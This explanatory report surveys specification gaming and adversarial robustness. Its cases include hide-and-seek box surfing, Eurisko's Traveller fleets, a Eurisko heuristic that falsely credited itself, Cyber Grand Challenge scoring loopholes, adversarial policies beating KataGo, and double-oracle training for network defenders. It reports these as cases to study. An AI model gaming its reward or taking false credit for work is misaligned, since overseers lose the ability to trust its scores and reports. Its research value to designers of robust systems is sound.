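In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The arena contained three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout changed from game to game. Agents could move, grab objects in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it, so each team could stop the other from using the boxes and ramps.

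Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward. On each later step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also received −10 for going too far outside the play area. They received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

Leaving that penalty aside, and without discounting, each side's total can range from −144 to 144. If the hiders seal themselves in a fort, they score 144 and the seekers score −144. The seekers can then raise their reward only by finding a way into the fort, however thoroughly they search the rest of the arena. The reward is the same whether or not the designers meant to allow that way in. Agents explore partly at random, so a seeker may stumble on a trick that works, and training then makes the trick more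 common. The hiders now lose reward and need a new strategy. A single-player learner with a perfect score has no such pressure to keep searching.

Baker and colleagues observed six stages, listed here with the approximate number of games played before each appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | Who adapted | Games so far |
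|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Start of training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | 458 million |

The researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last, since the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along whether or not they are touching the ground, so an agent that grabs the box beneath it can move the box along with itself.

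The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort. Their reward still continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock everything.

Competition alone did not produce all six stages. With one hider, one seeker and no interior walls, the agents reached only two stages. Agents trained with small batches never reached the fourth. A short or simple training run that reveals no loopholes is therefore weak evidence that the rules have none.

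### Exploits and patches

Baker and colleagues list box surfing as one way agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Packt Hub describes other exploits from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders exploited the simulated contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

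The designers added the penalty of 10 to stop agents from running away. A hider gains at most 2 per step by being hidden instead of seen, so leaving the arena lowers its total reward if the penalty applies on every step outside. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost reward for taking objects outside.

A patch can also leave the main problem in place. This happened in a variant of the game in which the hiders had to protect food. The seekers earned a reward of 3 for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation period to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

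This happened even though the hiders received a penalty for going near the walls after the preparation period. Extending the penalty to the whole game doubled the training the agents needed to find the strategy, but they still found it. The hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner, so they could immobilise the seekers without standing near the wall.

An opponent may close a loophole before the designers do, but only if the loophole hurts that opponent and the opponent can counter it. In hide-and-seek, hiders could lock the boxes that seekers exploited, but seekers could do little about a hider who ran off the map. Neither side has a reason to close a loophole that benefits both, such as the peaceful gold-collecting that OpenAI's Dota 2 designers wanted to prevent.

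### Eurisko's fleets

Programs found gaps in contest rules long before modern reinforcement learning. In July 1981, players of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament in which each entrant designed a fleet on an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that each ship involved some fifty design choices, such as armour, fuel and engines. Most entrants built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun.

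Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program he had written to discover its own rules of thumb. He gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, each with a numerical rating of its worth. Eurisko simulated battles, then changed the fleets and revised the ratings based on the results. The rating for energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because armour easily stopped them in the simulated battles.

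After about 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) reproduces the full list, in which 75 of the ships are identical and have hollowed-out asteroids as hulls, which were cheap under the rules. In the first battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of Lenat's ships but lost 19 of its own 20, and Lenat won with 46 ships left.

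The fleet also included a few tiny ships that were almost impossible to hit. Eurisko found this design in a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was destroyed. The fleet carried other ships designed only to destroy such lifeboats, in case an opponent used them too.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Lenat, announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. He won again, and credited rules of thumb general enough to carry over. He said the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped. Hobby Pages describes the 1982 fleet as fast and unarmoured, nearly the opposite of the first, but again numerous, although its author could not find a list of the ships. If that is right, the new rules closed one loophole and left or opened another.

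Johnson's account of the design process and the second win rests largely on what Lenat said and wrote. Lenat divided the credit for the first win 60/40 between himself and the program, because he had read its results each morning, encouraged its best ideas and removed mistakes. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, neither the code nor technical specifications became public until Lenat's death in 2023, so for four decades outsiders could not check how much the program had contributed.

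The 1981 win is better supported. Pete, a Traveller player who searched for records of the tournaments, reports that issue 10 of the magazine *JTAS* printed the winning fleet. The title of national champion is more doubtful, because Hobby Pages lists three tournaments that year, with three winners and no play-off. According to Hobby Pages, the runner-up in San Mateo had a similar fleet of many fairly small, heavily armoured ships. That player had apparently found much of the same weakness in the rules, so the win is not strong evidence that finding it required Eurisko.

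Eurisko's own scoring had a loophole as well. The program recorded which rule of thumb had created each concept. During one run, Lenat noticed that a new rule's worth kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule found the most valuable concepts and inserted its own name as their creator.

### Scoring the Cyber Grand Challenge

The Traveller organisers changed their rules after a loophole had decided a tournament. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to anticipate loopholes in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking systems. In the final, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven systems defended identical sets of network programs, or services, and attacked each other's over 96 rounds. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they designed the scoring. In each round, a system received the following score for each service:

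score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies of the service the system broke into. Availability ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how many functional tests the service still passed and how much extra memory, processing time, waiting time and file space it used. An increase of up to 5% carried no penalty.

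The designers multiplied the factors because they wanted teams to do well on all of them. A program that does nothing, for instance, is perfectly secure but has zero availability, so its score is zero.

Patching also had disadvantages. When a system replaced a service with a repaired version, the service's availability was zero for one round, to represent the downtime a real repair might cause. Rivals could meanwhile download the new version and look for weaknesses in it. A system that makes no successful attacks earns 200 points per round for an intact service and 100 for a compromised one. It therefore loses 200 points by replacing an intact service, and recovers them once the patch has prevented two rounds of successful attacks.

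### Would doing nothing have won a prize?

During the final, rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so most precautionary patches protected services that nobody managed to attack. The blogger fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to calculate what a system would have scored if it never patched or attacked anything. He assumed that any attack that worked against a competitor in a given round would also have worked against this passive system.

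| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (first) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish (third) | 254,452 |
| The other four | 236,248 to 251,759 |

On these figures, a passive system would have come third, which eWeek reports carried a $750,000 prize. Even the winner, Mayhem, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, because it took too long to receive data.

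The exact ranking is less certain. fuzyll warns that some attacks may have failed only because every real competitor had already patched the flaw. His method doesn't count these attacks, though they would have worked against a system that never patched. His total implies 259 cases in which a service was compromised for a round, and 41 more such cases would have put the passive system behind Mechaphish.

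He also leaves the rivals' scores unchanged, although a passive system would have been an easy target. Breaking into one more competitor added one-sixth to a team's evaluation factor, worth up to 33 points per service per round. The data support the claim that doing nothing would have ranked well, but it could easily have placed fourth instead of third.

This result could mean that the scoring undervalued defence or that the competitors defended badly. Fuzyll's totals and the number of vulnerable services help to separate these explanations. Suppose a system makes no attacks, and its patches work perfectly without slowing anything down. If it patches all 82 services once as they appear, it loses 82 × 200 = 16,400 of a possible 284,400 points and scores 268,000. If it patches only after a break-in, it loses 300 points for each of 20 services, 100 in the round of the attack and 200 in the next.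 It then scores 278,400, more than Mayhem scored with attacks included.

The rules therefore rewarded good patching, but the competitors' patching fell short. At least two of them badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements. Another did not replace a patched service again, even when it received feedback that the service's availability was zero, because the team had removed the relevant code at the last minute. fuzyll likewise blames the difficulty of the task and the unfinished systems more than the game's design.

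The reward for good defence was small. Perfect patching after each attack would have scored only about 8% more than doing nothing, and a system had to be very reliable to gain anything from trying. In the qualifying round, the organisers had run their own attacks against every submission, and a system that returned the original program unchanged scored zero. They dropped these reference attacks for the final, where they were unlikely to work once competitors had started changing their programs. Price and colleagues now think keeping them might have encouraged more defence.

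### Other gaps in the scoring

One team's attacks exploited the way the organisers measured speed. After breaking into a service and scoring, its attack program started an infinite loop that used up processor time on the rival's machine. This could slow the rival's other services and reduce their availability. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to prevent teams from flooding one another with traffic, but a single successful attack was enough to start a loop. Price and colleagues did not measure how much the loops affected the scores.

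An attempt to make the scoring fairer created another loophole. Many of the programs were so small that a patch using one extra page of memory could reduce their availability to zero, so the organisers padded them with an unnecessary document and a calculation to check it. Teams found that they could remove the padding and use the saved memory and time for general-purpose defences, which protect a program without requiring anyone to find its flaw. The penalties for extra resources were partly meant to discourage those defences.

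The organisers also kept the performance measurements vague, partly to stop teams from gaming them. Some teams guessed wrongly about what the organisers were measuring. Price and colleagues recommend making such measurements transparent and testing the rules in advance by imagining different kinds of players, including one that does nothing, one that only attacks and one that only defends.

Hiding the rules gives little protection, because players can discover gaps through play. In a 2013 hacking contest, teams redeemed captured tokens worth 19 points each, and all the teams that redeemed the same token shared its points. LegitBS (2013), the group that ran the contest, reports that 14 of the 20 teams worked out that they could redeem their own tokens to leave less for their rivals. The organisers found a separate error in the scoring program but chose not to correct the results, reasoning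 that everyone had "played the game as implemented".

Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples includes a football agent that was supposed to score against a lone goalkeeper. It kicked the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper had to leave the goal open to throw it back in. Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes from artificial evolution describes a student contest in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program learned to place a piece extremely far away. Opponents that enlarged their internal map of the board to include the piece ran out of memory and crashed.

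### Exploit or ingenuity

Krakovna and colleagues offer no objective way to tell a hack from an ingenious solution. Box surfing shows the difficulty, since Baker and colleagues count it both as one of six stages of increasingly skilled play and as an unwanted exploit of the simulator.

A practical test is to change the feature of the game that a strategy relies on so that it matches the contest the designers care about, then play the same strategy again. If the strategy still works, it is good play for their purposes. Otherwise it is gaming. Fort building would probably pass, since real boxes also block the view. Box surfing would fail in a simulator where agents needed something to push against. Trapping the seekers would fail if seekers could move during the preparation period, but it would be good play if the designers wanted seekers to be unable to move then.

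When designers care about the game itself, a strategy that works under its rules is good play. AlphaGo's Move 37 qualifies because it worked under the rules of Go, even though people can dispute which version of the scoring rules applies. If the aim is skill at five-in-a-row, crashing the other player's program does not count as good play, because an opponent with more memory would play on. Editing the file that records a chess position does not count either, because the agent could not do the same to a physical board.

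A player can follow the rules and still earn a misleading score. The teams that redeemed their own tokens did nothing the organisers prohibited, but the points they gained this way would mislead anyone using the results to find the best hackers. The Cyber Grand Challenge's passive system would also have been legal, but the reference attacks from the qualifying round would have shown that it provided no defence.

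Changes to a simulator should make it more realistic, which may not mean removing every bug. Krakovna and colleagues point out that real systems have bugs too, so a program that manages traffic might exploit a flaw in the real routing software. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, one team planted a decoy flaw in its services that rivals could exploit on common analysis systems but not on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Real attackers also study copies of software on their own machines, so this trick might well work against them. The infinite loop might also work outside a simulator, since real programs on a shared machine can slow one another down.

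The designers also have to know how the game differs from the real contest, and they have often overlooked that difference. After a rule change, it helps to replay the old strategy before retraining the agent. If the hiders in the food game retrain after each change, they may find another way to trap the seekers, and a good result would not show whether the original strategy still worked.

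## Training opponents that stand in for the real adversary

Designers can't train a network defender on live intrusions, so they write or train a substitute intruder. The defender's score against that substitute is a proxy for how well it would do against a real intruder.

The substitute enters the defender's training as part of the environment. Suppose the attacker chooses action b in state s with probability μ(b | s), and T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ when the defender does a and the attacker does b. From the defender's side, the probability of reaching s′ after action a is

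P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

A different attacker means a different μ, and the return measures the defender's policy under one μ only.

### One guard and two machines

In the game with two machines, A worth 3 and B worth 1, a defender that trains against an attacker who always picks A learns to guard A every time. A best-responding attacker then takes B and gains 1 per round.

To find the equilibrium, let p be the probability that the defender guards A. An attack on A gains 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. A best-responding attacker takes whichever is larger, so the defender's worst-case loss is smallest where the two are equal:

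3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4 and a loss of 3/4.

The exploitability of always guarding A is therefore 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. No defender can guarantee a loss below 3/4, so a defender that loses 0 in training must be facing a weak opponent.

Retraining the defender against the new attacker doesn't help. The defender learns to guard B every time, so the attacker goes back to A and gains 3 per round, and exploitability rises to 2.25. The next defender guards A again, and the cycle repeats.

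Training against a perfect attacker isn't enough either. The equilibrium attacker picks A a quarter of the time. Against it, always guarding A loses ¾ × 1 on average and always guarding B loses ¼ × 3, both of which equal ¾. Every defender policy therefore gets the same return, so training doesn't favor the equilibrium policy over the worst one.

### Network defenders and changed scripts

CAGE 4 is a larger successor to the CAGE 2 simulator, with a team of defending agents and a scripted intruder. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) tests two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a hand-written modification of that intruder that has no new actions. The modified intruder attempts a break-in 80% of the time in a situation where the standard one does so 50% of the time, and it returns more often to machines it already controls. Once it has full control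 of a machine, it spends much less time exploring and more time on the two actions that directly reduce the defender's score.

| Defender | Score against standard intruder | Score against modified intruder |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as much. The first and second entries on the challenge's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, so a moderate change of opponent changed the defenders' scores by far more than that.

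Some of the drop probably comes from the modified intruder itself, which does more damage by design. Even the best possible defender would probably lose more points to it. A defender trained against the modified intruder would be a more informative comparison. If it also lost about 1,000 points, KEEP's training would explain little of the drop.

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan attacks using feedback from games against trained defenders. Four CAGE 4 defenders did far worse against the learned attacks than against the standard scripted attacker. Some of the learned attacks did things the script never does, such as avoiding decoys, which suggests that the defenders had relied on patterns in the script's behavior.

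*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that made the intruder harder to recognise. The defender protected a network of ten machines and could isolate a suspicious machine or move it to a decoy network. Trapping the intruder earned more reward than isolating it, and the best defenders learned to let it steal worthless data from the decoy. When the intruder also took actions that looked like those of ordinary users, it stole the real data most of the time. But in the published results, the defender was still training against the disguised intruder and failed to find a good policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disguise makes learning difficult than that a trained defender fails when its opponent changes.

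### Adversarial policies between simulated robots

Cleaner evidence comes from freezing a trained agent and training an opponent solely to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using contests between simulated robots that included wrestling and a football penalty shoot-out. The frozen agents, or victims, had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps and were rewarded only for the result. They could see what the victims did but not how the victims' networks worked.

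In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it hardly blocked. It collapsed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then tested a "masked" runner, which saw the blocker frozen in a typical starting position whatever it was really doing. As expected, masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%. But the masked runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by putting its body into positions that the runner's network handled badly when it observed them.

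These results also make it impossible to rank the players from best to worst. The adversary usually beats the ordinary runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. A designer who measures strength by results against a few standard opponents assumes that such a ranking exists.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they see. In wrestling, the attack worked much better between humanoids, where the victim saw 24 numbers describing the adversary's joints, than between four-legged robots, where it saw 15. This fits their explanation, but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

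Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against normal blockers. Including normal blockers in the training reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They used a more ordinary tactic, lying where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining may have made the runner harder to confuse.

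### Two attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were poor athletes by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. That explanation doesn't fit KataGo, which, with enough search, plays Go far better than any human. Like the robots, KataGo had learned by self-play. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

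The attackers could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary began with a random network and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. In Go, players surround territory with stones, and the game ends when both pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring that area, so the adversary won.

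Go players objected that this was a quirk of scoring. At the end of a game between people, the players agree which stones are dead and remove them, and on that basis KataGo would have won easily. Wang and colleagues replied that they had used rules KataGo was trained on, configured it to play by them, and switched off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo trained on many rule sets, but this one was at least as common as any other.

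Their reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing. The objection still matters for judging how well KataGo plays Go as people play it, because the attack depends on a rule that human players don't use.

Wang and colleagues first patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the entire ring, a loss that is disastrous under any scoring rules.

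The table gives the second adversary's results. A visit is one step of KataGo's search through possible continuations, and a few thousand visits per move are enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
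| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but at 10 million visits a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99%, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but people can copy its method. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

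A win rate like 97.3% only sets a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. The work on approximate exploitability found a similar weakness in a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games. Wang and colleagues report that its attackers won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

An idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium in theory, but two copies of a Go program that both misjudge ringed groups are unlikely to exploit each other's mistake.

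### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move.

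In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed two more rounds of this contest and tested two defences of their own. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its original network judged groups of stones by a local method that failed on large rings, so a different network might not share the weakness.

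| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same version | Another ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

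In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then barred it from recapturing. The other attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands one variation can easily handle the rest, but the networks seem to have learned to defend against particular shapes.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won just 4% at 4,096. But attacking still took much less computing power than defending. That adversary used less than 5% as much as the defender's whole training, and the gift adversary used 6%.

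Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. A defender's success against last year's attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist this year's, and generating varied attacks faster might improve defence more than further training against known ones.

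An intruder on a real network may not be able to play millions of games against a frozen copy of the defender. That would slow the search for weaknesses, but the human expert's wins suggest it would still be possible. Without retraining, the ring adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong Go programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while attackers probe them, but attackers could then try to manipulate the learning process.

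### The double-oracle algorithm

Alternating between attack and defence can go round in circles, as it did with the two machines. The double-oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping every policy it has found. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. The algorithm starts with a short list of policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which each side may use only the policies on its list. The result is a probability for each policy.
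2. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, drawing on all possible policies.
3. Add any new best response to the lists. If neither side can improve on its current mixture, stop.

The game with two machines takes three rounds.

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Defender's loss | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Attack A | Guard A, attack A | 0 | Attack B |
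| 2 | Guard A | Attack A, attack B | Guard A, attack B | 1 | Guard B |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Attack A, attack B | Guard A with probability 3/4, attack A with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | None |

In round 3, the defender can't simply switch to guarding B, because the attack on A is still on the attacker's list. The defender has to account for both attacks in the small game.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) credits McMahan and colleagues (2003) with showing that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes that the guarantee also requires a finite number of policies. That paper applies the algorithm to defenders who keep changing a system's configuration so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned about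 it. Even with only 50 states and three actions in each, there are 3⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to find a best response by trying them all.

Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses. *CyGym* (2025) describes this version, called policy-space response oracles, and the further difficulty of choosing among the many possible actions in network defence. If a defender can act on any set of machines at once, a network of 50 machines offers 2⁵⁰ possible sets, more than a thousand trillion, at every step. *CyGym* guides its search through them with a learned estimate of each action's value.

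The algorithm can stop too early when best responses are approximate. If the attacker's training in round 1 never tries machine B, neither side appears able to improve, and the algorithm returns a defender that always guards A, with a reported loss of 0. The reported loss is only as reliable as the search for attacks. A long record without a known exploit isn't much reassurance either, since players used KataGo for years before a trained adversary revealed the ring weakness.

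### Double oracle in network defence

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) trains a defender to decide which security alerts to investigate. In each round, a program computes the equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far, and reinforcement learning then trains a new attacker and a new defender against that mixture. Training ends only when neither does better than the policies already in use. By that test, the final defender is robust to an attacker trained specifically to beat it. None of the repaired Go programs was, but this result suggests that a freshly trained attacker cannot beat every learned defender.

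The test covers only attacks that the chosen learning method can find. The nature of the problem probably also helps, because a defender who can't investigate every alert can protect itself by being unpredictable, much like the guard with two machines. KataGo misjudged certain positions, and choosing moves at random would not correct that.

*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies the double-oracle algorithm to the defence of computer networks. The algorithm takes a lot of computation because every best response requires training an agent. The paper uses potential-based reward shaping to speed it up without changing either player's best responses.

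Palmer and colleagues also extend the algorithm to use several oracles for each side, so that it can compare different learning methods within one game. This should reduce the risk of stopping too early, since one method may find an attack that another misses, although methods with the same weakness would still miss the same attacks.

However well the search works, it finds an equilibrium of the game the designers wrote down, including any mistakes in its rewards. If the simulated intruder can't disguise itself, the defender won't learn to cope with disguise.

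Molina-Markham and colleagues argue for this reason that designers should treat network defence as a collection of games with uncertain and changing rules. They propose training and testing defenders on a range of networks, users and intruders generated by a program with adjustable probabilities. They add that the range can't be arbitrary, or the defender will have nothing consistent to learn. This approach still requires someone to decide which intruders are plausible.

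### The cost of assuming the worst

If designers are unsure about the attacker and assume the most capable one they can imagine, their defender can lose more than it needs to against a weaker one. In the game with two machines, the equilibrium defender loses 0.75 per round even to a naive attacker who always picks A.

Whether a defender should accept a more exploitable policy depends on who attacks. Suppose a share w of attackers are naive and always pick A, while the rest know the defender's policy and respond optimally. Always guarding A then loses 1 − w per round on average, so despite its exploitability of 1/4, it beats the equilibrium policy whenever more than a quarter of attackers are naive. This advantage holds as long as the mix of attackers stays the same, but the mix may change because attackers who notice that B is unguarded have a reason to switch targets.

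Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, studied a different kind of caution, in which designers overestimate what the attacker knows. They modified the Yawning Titan simulator so that both attacker and defender could learn. The attacker tried to spread ransomware and won if it controlled more than 80% of a 50-machine network. In the "optimistic" setting, it could observe only the machines it held and their neighbours, and not how vulnerable those machines were. In the "pessimistic" setting, it could observe everything the defender could.

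Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender in an optimistic setting and one in a pessimistic setting, then tested both against both types of attacker. Each defender did relatively better in the setting it had trained in, but the optimistic one did better on average. The pessimistic defender used the action with the highest penalty, restoring a machine, for 42% of its moves, compared with 33% for the optimistic one. It used fewer moves to make machines harder to attack. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker leads a defender to overreact to false alarms.

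Poor training explains at least part of the difference. Against the well-informed attacker, the defender lost so often that it learned to limit its losses and stopped looking for ways to win. Training it for longer made its results worse. The reward may have encouraged this behavior, because it penalized narrow defeats less. A better learner might have found a policy that worked well against both attackers, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance a defender must give up to prepare for a well-informed one.

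This also does not count against training with attackers that learn. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training. Designers can let an attacker search for the best response to their defender while giving the attacker only the information a real intruder would have. In Galinkin and colleagues' simulator, such an attacker learns but sees only the machines it controls and their neighbours. Training against this attacker produced the better of the two defenders.

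## Adversaries who distort what the defender learns from

A defender that keeps learning while attackers probe it, as Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go programs, learns from data that its opponent helps produce. An attacker who understands this can act so that the defender learns something false. The reward may have been a good proxy before the contest began, but it fails because the attacker gains by making it fail.

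### Adversarial Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways optimising a measure can destroy its connection with the goal behind it. The cause may be random error in the measure, extreme conditions in which an old pattern no longer holds, or a side effect of the optimiser's own actions. In *adversarial Goodhart*, the cause is another agent with different goals.

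In one model, a regulator can't observe its goal G directly, so it selects on a measure M = G + X, where X is everything that raises the measure without serving the goal. Another agent knows which measure the regulator will use and promotes the cases in which both X and its own gain are high. The regulator then selects those cases.

Suppose a network's owner buys whichever security product scores highest in a test. One product has a real quality of 7 and scores 7. A second has a real quality of only 4, and an intruder knows how to get past it. The intruder leaks the test questions to the second product's maker, which raises the product's score from 4 to 8, so the owner buys it. Without the intruder, the scores might still have been wrong, but the errors would not have systematically favoured the product that the intruder can beat.

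The label covers a wide range of cases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* accepts the category but calls it extremely broad compared with the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the same term for a model that manipulates the measure of its own performance, with no second player.

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) distinguishes several kinds of interference. An intruder can choose its actions to exploit what the defender believes. It can also create false evidence or hide true evidence, for example by setting off alerts where it has no interest. In *reward poisoning*, it breaks into the system that stores the defender's rewards and changes them. A defender can catch poisoning by comparing the stored rewards with a trustworthy copy, but this check doesn't detect misleading actions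 because the records of those actions are accurate.

### Stackelberg security games

The clearest results on misleading actions come from Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a randomised patrol schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems based on these games.

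The defender has fewer guards than targets. For each target i it chooses cᵢ, the probability that a guard is there, and these probabilities can't add up to more than the number of guards. The attacker can learn the probabilities through surveillance but not where the guards will be on a given day. By attacking target i, it expects to get

(1 − cᵢ) × (gain if unguarded) + cᵢ × (penalty if guarded)

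In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender chooses the probabilities of guarding each target that give it the best outcome, given that the attacker will pick its own best target. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the theory assumes that it picks the one the defender prefers. The defender can induce this choice by guarding that target very slightly less.

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, which the defender and the attacker value differently. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses 1 at A or 3 at B. The attacker gains nothing from a guarded target. For example, A might hold cash, and B records that are worth more to their owner than to a thief.

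The defender guards A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. It would much rather lose A than B, so it guards A as heavily as it can without making the attacker switch to B. The attacker's values are the same as in the earlier two-machine game, so that limit is again p = 3/4. The attacker attacks A, and on average it gains 3/4 and the defender loses 1/4.

### An attacker with false preferences

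This calculation requires knowing the attacker's values. A defender that doesn't know them can try different schedules and observe which target the attacker chooses. At p = 1/2, the attacker chooses A, which is worth 1.5 to it, while B is worth 0.5. At p = 0.8, it switches to B, because A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.8. By repeatedly halving the range that contains the switch, the defender soon locates it at p = 3/4 and concludes that the attacker values A three times as much as B.

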